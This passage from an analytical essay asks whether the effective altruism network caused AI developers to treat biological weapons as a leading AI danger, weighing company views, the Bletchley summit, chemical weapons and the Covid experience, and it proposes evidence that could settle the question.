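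Differences between companies are more informative. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and a critic of effective altruism, told VentureBeat that he did not think language models posed an existential threat. Cohere staff later helped to write the most sceptical review of the evidence on biology. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, said that he and his company were not part of the effective altruism movement, and he was also unworried about attackers obtaining a model. We would expect these views if the network explanation were right. But both companies sold mainly to businesses and had commercial reasons to play down the danger, and neither was making the most capable models.

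The 28 governments' support for the Bletchley Declaration may not be independent evidence that biology would have become a leading concern without the effective altruism network. Britain hosted the summit, and Bordelon reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated the country's work on regulating advanced AI. Companies with fewer ties to the network, such as Meta, also came to treat biology as a leading danger, but only after they had accepted the White House's list.

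Chemical weapons are a better test of whether vividness was enough to make a danger a priority. They are frightening and easy to understand, and the drug-discovery exercise of 2022 had given them the most memorable demonstration of all, yet developers put biology ahead of chemistry. This was probably in large part because diseases can be contagious. Contagion matters most to people who rank dangers by the worst possible outcome, as existential-risk writers do, though Covid had taught everyone else about it too.

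The most likely explanation combines the two. People who already feared engineered pandemics got biology tested early, before there was much evidence, and a public that had just lived through Covid found their warning easy to believe. On this view, the network mainly affected timing. Without it, developers might have focused on biology a year or two later, perhaps after a controlled trial.

Several kinds of evidence could show whether this is right. OpenAI could say who proposed biorisk as a subject for GPT-4's testers in August 2022, and why. If staff suggested it because users were asking about pathogens, the network would matter less than if the idea came from existential-risk researchers. Drafts of the July 2023 commitments would show who put weapons in the first item. Documents that developers in other countries wrote before the White House published its list would show whether people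 with no connection to Open Philanthropy ranked the dangers the same way.
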